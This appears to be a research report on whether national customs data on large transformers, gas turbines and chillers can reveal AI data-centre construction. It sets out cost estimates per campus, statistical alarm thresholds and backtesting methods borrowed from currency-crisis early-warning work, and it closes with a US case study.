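The United States imported $1.91 billion under 8504.23 in 2023 and Saudi Arabia $267 million, according to OEC's *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*. If all its equipment under this code had arrived within a year, a 1 GW campus would therefore have added 2% to 3% to American imports, 15% to 30% to Saudi imports and 25% to 50% to Emirati imports. A 200 MW campus would have added 5% to 10% in the UAE. Whether such a jump stands out depends on how much the totals vary in ordinary years.

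Imports of smaller transformers may be more revealing. Nearly all the power passes through them too, so a 1 GW campus needs roughly another 1,970 MVA. Taishan Transformer lists 2,500 kVA units at $50,000 to $90,000, so the campus's units would cost $39 million to $71 million. The UAE's 2023 imports under the two smaller-transformer codes came to about $55 million, so one campus could roughly double them. But more countries make small transformers themselves. Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports supplied only half of American distribution transformers in 2025.

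### How far the estimate could be out

| Input, for large transformers | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power of a site estimated at 1,000 MW | 710 MW | 1,400 MW | 2.0 |
| Price per kVA | $20 | $40 | 2.0 |
| Share imported | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Spare capacity | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Overhead | 1.2 | 1.67 | 1.4 |
| Power factor | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's margin, a factor of 1.4 either way. The ranges for import share, spare capacity and power factor are assumptions. Even with IT power fixed at 1,000 MW, the result runs from $15 million with every other input set low to $148 million with every other input set high. Better data on cooling overhead would barely narrow that range, but real contract prices, or a local engineer's knowledge of which factories supply the country, would help far more.

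Two features of a site can change the estimate more than anything in the table. If a campus takes power at 500 kV and lowers it to 138 kV before stepping it down to 34.5 kV, every megawatt passes through two large transformers and the total doubles. If a suitable substation is already nearby, as at Abilene, the first halls may need no new large transformers.

The formula also gives the equipment a campus uses, which can be more than the campus adds to national imports. Wood Mackenzie put the American shortage of power transformers at 30% in 2025, and its *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* puts it at 15% in 2026. Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins, says in Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) that in a shortage transformers go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". When a data centre outbids a utility for a place in a factory's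 schedule, the country imports the same number of transformers as before, so the purchase doesn't show up in the trade figures.

It is unclear how long this will last. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) models American supply. In its baseline scenario, manufacturers can largely meet general demand for transformers until 2030, but by then data centres face a shortfall of 4.7 GVA, or 40% of what they need. If Wood Mackenzie's estimates are more accurate, data centres may already have been displacing other buyers in the years the backtest covers.

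### Gas turbines, with and without on-site generation

A campus that takes all its power from the grid imports no turbines. The electricity company may buy some to serve it, but they could arrive years earlier or later and would look like any other power-station order.

For a campus that generates its own power, the value of imported turbines is IT power × overhead × spare capacity × price per kW × share imported. With an overhead of 1.25 and one spare turbine for every five in use, a campus with 1 GW of IT power needs 1,000 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 1,500 MW of turbines, and one with 200 MW needs 300 MW.

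Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts that turbines will cost $600 per kW by the end of 2027, up 195% since 2019, which implies about $200 in 2019. Customs values for 2024 to 2026 should fall in between, since they mostly reflect contracts signed years earlier. The cost of whole plants allows a closer estimate. Combined-cycle plants, which also use the turbines' exhaust heat to make steam, cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kW if they are due for completion in 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis reported by the American Public Power Association. Wood Mackenzie puts the turbines at 20% to 30% of the cost of such plants, or about $220 to $430 per kW. This is probably a little low for gas turbines running alone, because part of a combined-cycle plant's output comes from steam.

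At $220 to $430, a 1 GW campus with its own generation would import $330 million to $645 million of turbines, and a 200 MW campus $66 million to $129 million. At $600, the figures are $900 million and $180 million. At most of these prices, even the smaller campus's turbine imports would exceed the upper transformer estimate for the 1 GW campus.

Much of this would not show up in US import data, because the United States makes its own turbines. It exported $2.35 billion under 8411.82 in 2023 and imported $364 million, according to OEC, so an American campus could install a gigawatt of turbines without importing any. The Gulf countries and Malaysia mostly have to import turbines of this size.

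### Chillers

A data centre needs enough cooling capacity to match its IT power, plus about 5% for lights and power supplies, then another 20% for spare machines. A 1 GW campus therefore needs about 1,260 MW of cooling, and a 200 MW campus about 250 MW. If the 121 chillers that Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 were enough for the 239 MW running there a few weeks later, each handled about 2 MW of IT power. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would have 500 or more chillers.

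Chiller makers seldom publish prices either, and no vendor's guide is available to support a price range. At an assumed $100 to $300 per kW of cooling, chillers would add $126–378 million for a 1 GW campus and $25–76 million for a 200 MW one. They would add more than the large transformers at any price above about $63 per kW, so that ranking is more certain than the dollar amounts.

This assumes that chillers remove all the heat. Some liquid-cooled chips can use water warm enough to be cooled outdoors by fans and coils for much of the year, so a site built around them may need far fewer chillers. This is harder in the Gulf summer.

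### Rising prices look like rising quantities

Import values are price times quantity, and prices have risen enough that the increase could be mistaken for a data centre. Power transformers cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Power Magazine. A country that bought $100 million of large transformers in 2019 would have paid $177 million for the same ones in 2025. The extra $77 million is almost as much as the upper estimate for a 1 GW campus.

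Adjusting for the price of copper and steel would remove only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled as demand outgrew supply, so the adjusted figures would still include the extra profit and overstate how much equipment was imported.

Quantities are a better measure than values where a country publishes them. The number of units is the simplest quantity, but it counts a 12 MVA transformer the same as a 250 MVA one. Weight is better, because a bigger transformer needs more steel, copper and oil. Weight also avoids the price problem for chillers and turbines, though a light turbine derived from a jet engine produces more power per tonne than a heavy industrial one.

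Turbine import values will keep rising whatever happens to AI. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kW than its 2025 orders. Customs offices will record those prices only when the machines arrive, in many cases around 2030. An analyst reading import values that year could mistake the 2026 price rises for new construction.

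### Delivery times

The average wait for a power transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports an average of 128 weeks in mid-2025, compared with 44 for switchgear. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives slightly shorter waits for 2026, at more than 12 months for most units and 24 months for the largest.

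These waits are longer than some of the builds. With a 128-week wait, a transformer that went into service at Abilene in September 2025 would need to have been ordered by about April 2023, a year before crews cleared the land. Colossus 1 went from ground-breaking to first power in less than four months, so a new large transformer ordered at ground-breaking would not have arrived in time at normal delivery speeds. Its equipment must have come from stock, from another buyer's order, or from an order placed before work on the site began. In each case, the transformers could have entered the country well before the project started.

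Turbines take even longer. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports delivery times of up to five years, and Wood Mackenzie gives six. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031. By October it had sold places for 2032. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that buyers often pay a 20% to 25% deposit to hold a place before they have hired a builder or settled the fuel supply. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their power. Manufacturers' order books may therefore give warning years before customs statistics can.

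Deliveries for one campus are also spread out, because developers build in phases and take equipment as factories finish it. If the eight transformers for a 1 GW campus arrive over three years, the yearly addition falls to $13–26 million, or 8% to 17% of what the UAE imported in 2023. Comparing each year with the last would show one modest increase, then no further rise for two years. Adding up several years' imports above the normal level would capture the full amount, but only after much of the campus was running.

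### Comparing the three as evidence

| | Large transformers | Gas turbines | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW campus (calculated) | $8–16 million | None, or $66–129 million with on-site generation | $25–76 million, at an assumed price |
| 1 GW campus (calculated) | $39–79 million | None, or $330–645 million with on-site generation | $126–378 million, at an assumed price |
| Main other buyers | Utilities, power stations, heavy industry | Utilities, oil and gas companies | Hotels, hospitals, offices, factories |
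| Arrival | Months before first power | Before or with the first halls | As each hall nears completion |

Turbines leave by far the largest trace in import data, but only at sites that generate their own power. Ehsan reports that about 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers, and only 20% are buying for data centres, so an unexplained turbine order is more likely to mean a power station. The order is stronger evidence of a data centre if the government has announced no power station.

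A data centre should add more to chiller imports than to transformer imports at any plausible price, but every hot country buys chillers all the time. Chillers also arrive late, so they are probably most useful as supporting evidence when transformer imports have already raised suspicion.

Of the three, large transformers leave the smallest trace in import data and have the narrowest range of buyers. American utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformers, while data centres have bought Chinese units above 100 MVA to shorten the wait, according to Wood Mackenzie. A Chinese transformer in the largest American size category is therefore more likely than most to be for a data centre, although a 2026 executive order restricting such equipment may end these imports.

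Requiring transformer and chiller imports to rise together would rule out a utility that is only replacing old substations, but not a new airport or city district, which needs both. Server imports could be used to distinguish a data centre from those projects, but servers arrive last.

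## Setting an alarm threshold and scoring the result

The estimated $39–79 million of large transformers for a 1 GW campus has to stand out from ordinary changes in imports. The analyst therefore has to measure how much imports varied before the AI builds and base the alarm threshold for later years on that variation.

### The procedure

1. Choose baseline years that end before the country's first large AI build.
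2. Calculate the alarm threshold from those years and freeze the rule, which means writing down every choice before looking at later figures.
3. Feed in the later import figures one release at a time, as they stood on the day of publication.
4. Record each alarm with the date of the release that triggered it.
5. Compare the alarms with the known builds and the controls, and score them.

The baseline must include only years that an analyst at the time could have known were clean. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, faced the same problem when they tested whether earlier models would have predicted the Asian financial crisis of 1997. One model was designed to predict crises within the next 24 months. Someone using it in April 1997 could fit it only to data up to April 1995, because nobody yet knew whether a crisis would follow the later months. In Malaysia, crews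 broke ground at Nusajaya in June 2023, but an analyst in early 2024 might not have heard about it and so might have included 2023 in the baseline. Equipment for that first campus would then have raised the threshold for detecting the second.

Freezing the rule means fixing the tariff codes, the baseline years, the threshold, the controls, any price adjustment and the choice between value and weight. It also means fixing the scoring window, the period in which an alarm counts as a hit. A reasonable window runs from a year before ground-breaking to full power. A much longer one would make the rule look more accurate than it is, because in a country with constant construction almost any alarm would count as a hit.

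### Thresholds from imports in 2015 to 2019

The years 2015 to 2019 precede the AI builds in Malaysia and the Gulf, as well as the recent rise in transformer prices. The table gives imports under 8504.23 in millions of dollars, from the trade-data pages *Malaysia*, *United Arab Emirates*, *Saudi Arabia* and *United States*. The American series is there for comparison, though it has no clean years.

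| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 69.5 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| UAE | 156.1 | 173.1 | 160.8 | 109.8 | 123.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 501.0 | 542.7 | 290.0 | 94.6 | 168.2 |
| United States | 1,065.2 | 1,063.8 | 857.7 | 872.1 | 890.7 |

These pages republish data that others collected. They give the 2019 values to the cent and the earlier ones in whole dollars, without explanation, so the 2019 values may come from a different source. Anyone running the test should first check all four series against UN Comtrade or WITS, the World Bank's trade database.

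A common way to set the threshold is a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next ordinary year 95% of the time. Its upper limit is:

threshold = mean + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

The standard deviation measures how far the yearly figures typically lie from their mean, and n is the number of baseline years. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger when there are fewer baseline years, because they give a rougher estimate of the variation. For five years t is 2.776, which puts the threshold 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. An ordinary year should exceed the threshold 2.5% of the time and fall below the bottom of the interval another 2.5% of the time.

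| Calculated, $ million | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest visible jump | Threshold | Visible jump at 2025 prices | Threshold at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 54 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 47 | 143 |
| UAE | 145 | 27 | 82 | 226 | 145 | 400 |
| Saudi Arabia | 319 | 198 | 603 | 922 | 1,067 | 1,632 |
| United States | 950 | 105 | 320 | 1,270 | 567 | 2,248 |

The smallest visible jump is the increase in imports that would lift an average year to the threshold. At baseline prices, a 1 GW campus would comfortably exceed that in Malaysia but fall just short in the UAE, even at the top of the $39–79 million range. Reaching the threshold would take at least eight such campuses in the same year in Saudi Arabia, and at least five in the United States, where about a fifth of the transformers would be made domestically.

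This comparison is too generous because the campus estimate uses recent transformer prices and the baseline uses old ones. If the 77% rise in power transformer prices between 2019 and 2025 applied everywhere, the transformers imported in an average baseline year would have cost $96 million in Malaysia, $256 million in the UAE and $1,681 million in the United States. Each figure exceeds that country's unadjusted threshold, so price rises alone would have triggered false alarms in all three countries.

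The last two columns of the table correct for this by multiplying everything by 1.77. The smallest visible jump in Malaysia is then $47 million, which is inside the range for a 1 GW campus, so whether the campus would be visible depends on what its owner paid. In the UAE the smallest visible jump is $145 million, nearly twice the top of that range. The 77% adjustment is an average over many kinds of transformer and may not fit the Gulf or Malaysia well.

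The choice of baseline years matters just as much. Malaysia's imports barely changed from 2016 to 2019, and most of the variation comes from 2015. Without that year, the smallest detectable jump at baseline prices falls from $27 million to $8 million, and even a 200 MW campus might be detectable. The data don't show whether 2015 was unusual or whether such years recur regularly. An analyst who already knew about the Johor campuses would be tempted to drop 2015, so the baseline years have to be chosen before the test is run.

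More years of data would lower the threshold if they resembled the present. With 20 years that varied as much as these five, the threshold would lie only 2.14 standard deviations above the mean, and the visible jump at baseline prices would be $19 million in Malaysia and $58 million in the UAE. The series go back to 1991, but grids and industries were much smaller then.

The formula also assumes that years vary independently and follow a bell curve. Saudi imports don't fit those assumptions, because large power projects drove them above $500 million two years in a row before imports collapsed. A cruder rule, which doesn't assume a bell curve, sets the threshold at the highest baseline year. If nothing has changed, a sixth year has a one in six chance of exceeding the previous five. That 17% false-alarm rate is far too high for a rule applied to dozens of countries every year.

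### Trends, comparison countries and monthly data

If imports are growing steadily, the baseline mean is a poor guide to later years. An analyst can instead fit a straight line to the baseline and look for years when imports are far above it. This works best with a long baseline and a short projection. The line through the five Saudi values falls by $111 million a year and gives negative imports for 2020. In Malaysia, the line fits the baseline better than the mean does, but any error in its slope grows with every year of projection. By 2023, the smallest visible jump at baseline prices would be $43 million with the line, compared with $27 million with the mean.

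Comparing each year's imports with the previous year's is simpler still, but a recovery from a slump then looks like data centre construction. OEC reports that Emirati imports of large transformers rose by $107 million in 2023, more than a 1 GW campus would add. But TrendEconomy puts that year's imports at $158 million, only slightly above the baseline mean of $145 million. A rule based on the yearly change would probably have raised an alarm even though a rule based on the level would not.

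World trade in large transformers grew by 43.6% between 2022 and 2023, according to OEC. Comparing a country with its neighbours would remove the effect of a shared rise like this, but only if their imports normally move together. Emirati and Saudi imports did so in the baseline years, with a correlation of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Predicting Emirati imports from Saudi ones would reduce the smallest detectable jump in the UAE from $82 million to about $48 million, if Saudi imports were near their average. But a correlation over five years may be due to chance, and Saudi Arabia has been building its own AI data centres since 2025. Oman and Kuwait would be safer choices if their imports follow the UAE's as closely.

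A comparison country's imports can also jump for unrelated reasons. China's imports rose from $39 million in 2016 to $135 million in 2017, according to the trade-data page *China*. OEC reports that in 2023 Russia's rose by $294 million and Spain's by $115 million. Subtracting any of these increases from another country's imports could have hidden a real build there. Averaging several comparison countries reduces this risk. If Russia or Spain had served as a control, either jump might well have counted as a false alarm.

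Monthly data help mainly with speed. A transformer that clears customs in January appears in the annual total only after the year ends, whereas Malaysia's statistics office appears to publish each month's trade about five weeks after the month closes, judging by the release dates in its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. Sixty monthly values are less of an improvement on five annual ones than they may look, because large transformers arrive a few at a time. One 250 MVA unit costs $5–10 million at the prices assumed earlier, and Malaysia's baseline imports averaged $4.5 million a month, so a single purchase by an electricity company could double or triple the month's total. A running 12-month total, updated every month, smooths out single deliveries and keeps most of the speed.

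Monthly figures detailed enough for this are harder to find. OEC's monthly page for Malaysia covers heading 8504 as a whole, and its growth figures imply imports of about 770 million ringgit (roughly $180 million) in October 2024. Imports of large transformers would not be noticeable in that total.

Adding up imports over several years works better for campuses built in phases. Suppose the transformers for a campus in Malaysia arrive in equal shares over three years. The three deliveries would have to total about $80 million at baseline prices for any one year to reach the threshold. Comparing the three-year total with three ordinary years would lower the required amount to $54 million, because years of high and low imports partly cancel out.

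### Revised figures and data vintages

Statistical offices correct their figures after publishing them. GASTAT's monthly report, *Merchandise Exports and Imports of The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, carries a note that it may change if the information is updated. A backtest therefore needs the right data vintage, meaning the series as it stood on the date being tested.

OEC's figures for the United States show how much this can matter. An earlier edition of its page on large transformers puts American imports for 2022 at $1.02 billion. The later edition gives $1.91 billion for 2023, an increase of $655 million over the year, which implies about $1.26 billion for 2022. That is nearly a quarter higher than the earlier figure, although the two editions' world totals for 2022 are almost identical, at $4.54 billion and $4.57 billion. OEC's pages don't include an explanation for the difference. Against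 the unadjusted American threshold of $1.27 billion, the first figure is an ordinary year and the second is within $15 million of an alarm, but an analyst who downloads the series today gets only one of them.

Research on financial crises has measured how using revised data affects detection. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) fitted warning thresholds to data from eight emerging economies for 1990 to 2009, then applied them to the following years, which contained six crises. It ran the test with both revised data and the estimates available at the time. One indicator was the change in import cover, the number of months of imports that a country's foreign reserves could pay for. With a strict threshold, the test detected two of the six crises using the revised data and none using the early estimates. With a looser threshold,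 it detected all six using the revised data and four using the early estimates.

Their early estimates were forecasts made at the start of each year, while customs totals are based on actual declarations, so revisions should probably distort a test on imports less. But the bias is likely to be in the same direction, so a backtest on today's data will tend to make the rule look better than it would have been at the time.

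Old versions of trade data are hard to obtain. An analyst can look for saved copies of official releases or earlier editions of databases such as OEC's. If none exist, the analyst can use what economists call quasi-real-time data, meaning today's figures, each used only from the date its first version came out. This accounts for the publication delay but not the revisions. The test is then worth rerunning with each value raised and lowered by a quarter, about the size of the American discrepancy, to see which alarms still go off.

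### Measuring hits, false alarms and warning time

Three numbers summarise a backtest. The detection rate is the share of real builds that the rule catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of build-free country-years in which it raises an alarm anyway:

detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

The analyst should report the third number, warning time, separately because a detection rate ignores timing. *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, a paper on financial crises, points out that the usual ranking of indicators gives a signal 12 months before a crisis the same credit as one a month before. For data centres, the analyst should list the warning time of each hit, including negative times, and leave misses out of the average rather than count them as zero.

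In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) developed the signals approach to currency crises, the best-known attempt to combine the first two measures. They monitored economic indicators, such as exports and share prices, and treated an indicator crossing its threshold as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. The thresholds were percentiles of each country's own history, so a signal might mean, for example, that credit was growing faster than in 80% of that country's past months. The percentile was the same for every country, but the matching growth rate or level could differ widely. If the same method were used for transformer imports, Saudi Arabia's could jump much more than Malaysia's before triggering an alarm, as they can under the prediction limits.

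To choose the percentile, they minimised the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate

A ratio of 1 means alarms are as common without a crisis as before one, so the indicator is useless. A ratio of 0.25 means alarms are four times as common before a crisis. The ratio is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio.

The same calculation can estimate how the transformer rule would perform if all the large transformers for a 1 GW campus arrived in one year, at 2025 prices, and the five baseline years were representative. The probability of an alarm would be 33% to 93% in Malaysia and 6% to 14% in the UAE, depending on the price per kVA, and about 3% in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Without a campus, it would be 2.5% in all four countries. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 13 and 37 in Malaysia, between 2 and 6 in the UAE, and barely above 1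 in the other two countries, where an alarm would provide almost no evidence about whether a campus exists.

Berg and Pattillo backtested the signals approach. They fitted the thresholds to data up to April 1995 and combined the indicators into a single estimated probability of a crisis, giving more weight to indicators with a lower noise-to-signal ratio. Then they applied the model to May 1995 through 1997. When they counted any probability above 25% as an alarm, the model caught 31 of the 122 monthly observations that preceded a crisis and raised 52 false alarms among the other 338.

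| | Alarm above 25% | Alarm above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 83 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 15% | 0.3% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 63% | 17% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio (calculated) | 0.61 | 0.07 |

At the 25% cutoff, the model still did better than guessing. A crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 24% of the observations without an alarm. But the table also shows a weakness of the noise-to-signal ratio, which can be excellent for a rule that hardly ever raises an alarm. The ratio strongly favours the 50% cutoff, at which the model missed 96% of the pre-crisis observations.

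Boonman and colleagues therefore also use a loss function, which lets the user decide how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, and θ is a number between 0 and 1. A government that fears missing a hidden campus far more than wasting an investigation would set θ close to 1. With θ at 0.8, the loss in Berg and Pattillo's test is 0.63 for the 25% cutoff and 0.77 for the 50% cutoff, so the looser 25% cutoff is better. Like the threshold, θ has to be fixed before the results are known.

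Later studies of the signals approach reached conclusions similar to Berg and Pattillo's. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an extended version anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, lists these as a high false-alarm rate and an inability to predict exactly when a crisis would come. The data centre test has far less data than these models, which used decades of monthly data on more than 20 countries and about 70 crises.

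### How little four countries can prove

Suppose the rule catches the builds in all four countries. Its detection rate in the test is 100%, but a mediocre rule could have done the same by luck. The standard check is to find the lowest true detection rate, p, that would still produce four hits in four at least 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁴ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.40, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 100%. With three hits in four, it runs from about 19% to 99%.

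Scoring all eight builds separately would make the interval narrower than the evidence justifies, because several builds share an import series and so are not independent. It would take about 36 independent detections with no misses to show, with the same confidence, that the detection rate is above 90%.

False alarms are easier to study because many more countries lack large AI builds than have them. Even so, 20 control years without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Years from the same country also tend to resemble each other, so five years from each of four countries provide less information than 20 independent years.

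### The cost of watching many codes

Berg and Pattillo warn that when there are few crises and many possible indicators, a search will find some indicators that appear, by chance, to have predicted the crises. They recalculated the noise-to-signal ratios for the 15 indicators Kaminsky and her co-authors had started with, plus two more. Several did worse than random guessing. Growth in bank deposits, for example, had a ratio of 1.63.

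An analyst can make the same mistake with tariff codes. The earlier table lists eight codes for power and cooling equipment. If each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary year, and the codes vary independently, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18%, in one year and 56% over four years. An analyst who reported only the code that raised an alarm would therefore have a hit over four years in more than half of all countries with no data centre. In practice the codes partly move together, which lowers these figures somewhat.

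Raising the threshold for every code can bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 2.5%, but it makes each code less sensitive. With eight codes and five baseline years, the threshold rises from 3.04 to about 5.8 standard deviations. The smallest detectable jump in imports of large transformers, at baseline prices, would rise from $27 million to $51 million in Malaysia and from $82 million to about $155 million in the UAE.

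The test loses less sensitivity if the analyst names one code in advance as the main test and uses the others only to check any alarm it raises. The code for large transformers is the natural choice for a campus on the grid, and the code for gas turbines is the natural choice for one that generates its own power. An analyst looking for undeclared sites doesn't know which kind to expect, so testing both codes at half the false-alarm rate each is probably the best compromise.

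## The United States: a national boom that does not point to a site

The United States imports more large transformers than any other country and has most of the known AI campuses. Against the 2015–2019 baseline, its imports under HS code 8504.23 trigger an alarm if they exceed $1.27 billion a year, or $2.25 billion if the threshold is adjusted for price rises up to 2025. Imports have almost certainly passed both thresholds, but neither alarm can be traced to an AI campus.

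### Imports of large transformers since 2019

A search in December 2026 found no published annual total for 2024 or 2025. The published total for January 2026 was $322.7 million. Korean customs records help fill the gap. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ultra-High Voltage Transformer Exports to U.S. Surpass 1 Trillion Won*, South Korea exported $258 million of large transformers to the United States in 2023, $403 million in 2024 and $691 million in the first eleven months of 2025.

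| | Imports under 8504.23, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 average | 950 | Published figures |
| 2019 | 891 | Published |
| 2022 | 1,020 or 1,260 | Two editions of OEC's page |
| 2023 | 1,910 | Published |
| 2024 | 2,060–2,990 | Calculated from Korean exports |
| 2025 | 2,410–5,580 | Calculated from Korean exports |
| 2026 | 3,870 | Calculated, twelve times January |

The low estimates assume that all other suppliers together sold as much as in 2023, so they add only the growth in Korean sales to that year's total. The high estimates assume that South Korea kept its 2023 share of 13.5%, and are probably too high because Korean makers have been gaining market share. Their share of American imports of substation equipment, a broader category, rose from 4.4% in 2020 to 15.6% in 2025, according to *Korea's power equipment exports double in past 5 years* (Nam, 2026).

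The January 2026 level is plausible, though the month may have been unusual. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the American market for transformers above 10 MVA has grown by nearly 300% since 2020. If that growth is in dollars, one would expect imports of about four times the old average.

The unadjusted alarm would have come first. If imports rose evenly through 2023, the running 12-month total passed $1.27 billion between January and April, depending on which 2022 figure is right. American trade figures come out about five weeks after the month ends (U.S. Census Bureau and BEA's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026) appeared on 3 September), so the alarm would have sounded by June 2023. That is 13 months before Colossus 1 was public and 19 months before the Abilene announcement. It is also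 within New Carlisle's scoring window, which opened in February 2023. On paper, the rule scores a hit with a long warning time.

The price-adjusted alarm would have come later. The running total passed $2.25 billion in about April 2024 on the high estimates and in about July 2025 on the low ones. Allowing for the delay in publication, the alarm would have come between seven months before the Abilene announcement and eight months after it.

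Anyone with access to the official series can replace these estimates with actual figures. CEIC's *United States Imports* gives monthly imports by six-digit code from 2002, so the US baseline could be much longer than five annual totals. Data from the ten-digit line for units above 100 MVA, which Wove's *Having a power handling capacity exceeding 100,000 kVA* lists separately, would be even better.

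### Prices, power plants and old grids

American imports in 2023 were $960 million above the baseline average. At 2025 prices, the transformers imported in an average baseline year would have cost $731 million more. Higher prices could therefore explain about three-quarters of the excess, but prices may not have reached their 2025 level by 2023, so this share is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

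The four American campuses explain much less. They had about 3,450 MW of IT power running in late 2026. At $32–63 million of imported large transformers per gigawatt, they needed $110–217 million worth in total. Even if all of those transformers had arrived in 2023, before work on the ground had begun at any of the four sites, they would account for less than a quarter of that year's excess.

A stronger reason to doubt the 2023 hit is that imports also rose in the rest of the world that year. They grew by about 40%, based on OEC's world totals minus American imports, compared with 52% in the United States. Most other countries had no sizeable AI build, so whatever raised their imports probably raised American imports too.

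Several other causes are well documented, though nobody has divided the import figures among them. According to Kizhakedath, American demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, against 116% for substation transformers. Step-up transformers connect power plants, including wind and solar farms, to the grid. Data centres that buy their power from the grid use substation transformers, so their demand falls mostly in the slower-growing group. EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* attributes a large part of the demand for both types to clean-energy projects. New factories also add to demand. Much of the grid is also wearing out. Asia Business Daily's *Large and Medium Transformer Exports Surpass USD 1 Billion* cites a National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimate that about 55% of the distribution transformers in service are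 more than 33 years old. Those are smaller units, but many large ones presumably date from the same decades.

By 2025, AI had probably become a larger part of the total. If three-quarters of the 15.7 GW in Epoch AI's hub is American, as in its older list, the imported transformers for that American capacity cost $380–740 million, or $125–250 million a year if they arrived over three years. On the low estimate, 2025 imports cost about $725 million more than baseline quantities would have at 2025 prices, so the tracked campuses would explain a sixth to a third of the excess. Doubling that share to allow for the capacity Epoch AI misses gives a third to two-thirds. At January 2026's rate of imports, the shares are about a third as large. AI construction likely accounts for a real part of the rise, but the import figures alone would also be consistent with almost none.

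### Korean exports by weight

South Korea's records also help separate quantities from prices. By October 2025, the value of its large-transformer exports to all countries was more than 30% higher than a year earlier, while their weight had grown by only about 4%. Prices and the share of costlier high-voltage units seem to have risen, while the amount of equipment barely grew.

By contrast, the American share of transformer exports rose from 36% in 2024 to 53% in the first ten months of 2025 by weight, and from 43% to more than 60% by value. Combining these figures gives growth of roughly 50% in the tonnage going to the United States and about 20% in the price per tonne. The calculation is rough because it compares ten months with a full year, but the country was almost certainly importing many more transformers, not merely paying more for them.

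The same figures imply that Korean makers shipped about a quarter less tonnage to all other countries, which complicates using those countries as a comparison. If American buyers outbid others for production slots in the same factories, imports elsewhere fall because of the American boom, and subtracting them would exaggerate the American rise. Being outbid could also hide data centre construction in another country by reducing its imports.

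The named orders point to the grid at least as much as to data centres. In September 2025, HD Hyundai Electric signed the largest contract in its history, worth 277.8 billion won (about $193 million), to supply 765 kV transformers and other equipment to the biggest power company in Texas. That is roughly two and a half times the maximum cost of large transformers for a 1 GW campus at the prices assumed earlier. Some of the new lines may eventually serve data centres, but an analyst who saw only the import total couldn't have told this order from equipment for three new campuses.

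### Waugh's list of AI-related goods

Data for single product codes are noisy, so a broad basket of goods might show the boom more clearly. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, built such a basket for all American trade. He had a language model compare each ten-digit product code with information about the industries that make or use the product, then rate its relevance to AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. The model rated 645 of the 18,364 codes as highly relevant, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

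Until the start of 2024, imports of high-relevance and low-relevance goods moved almost identically. By January 2026, the dollar value of high-relevance imports was 111% above its 2023 monthly average, while that of low-relevance imports was 14% below. Between the full years 2023 and 2025, the increases were 73% and 2.5%. The Minneapolis Fed puts high-relevance imports at $379 billion in 2025, which would be about 11% of American goods imports, whereas Waugh's abstract gives 23%. The growth rates agree, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the timing of the rise.

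According to the passage quoted by Conversable Economist, computer hardware makes up about half of this trade, and electrical equipment, networking, cooling and specialty materials make up the rest. The passage also says that hardware imports have grown by triple digits since 2023. If hardware at least doubled and was half of the 2025 total, everything else in the basket grew by at most about 50%. Servers and their parts, which are the last equipment to reach a site, therefore account for most of the break in 2024.

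Prices are a further problem, since Waugh doesn't separate them from quantities, as Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) points out.

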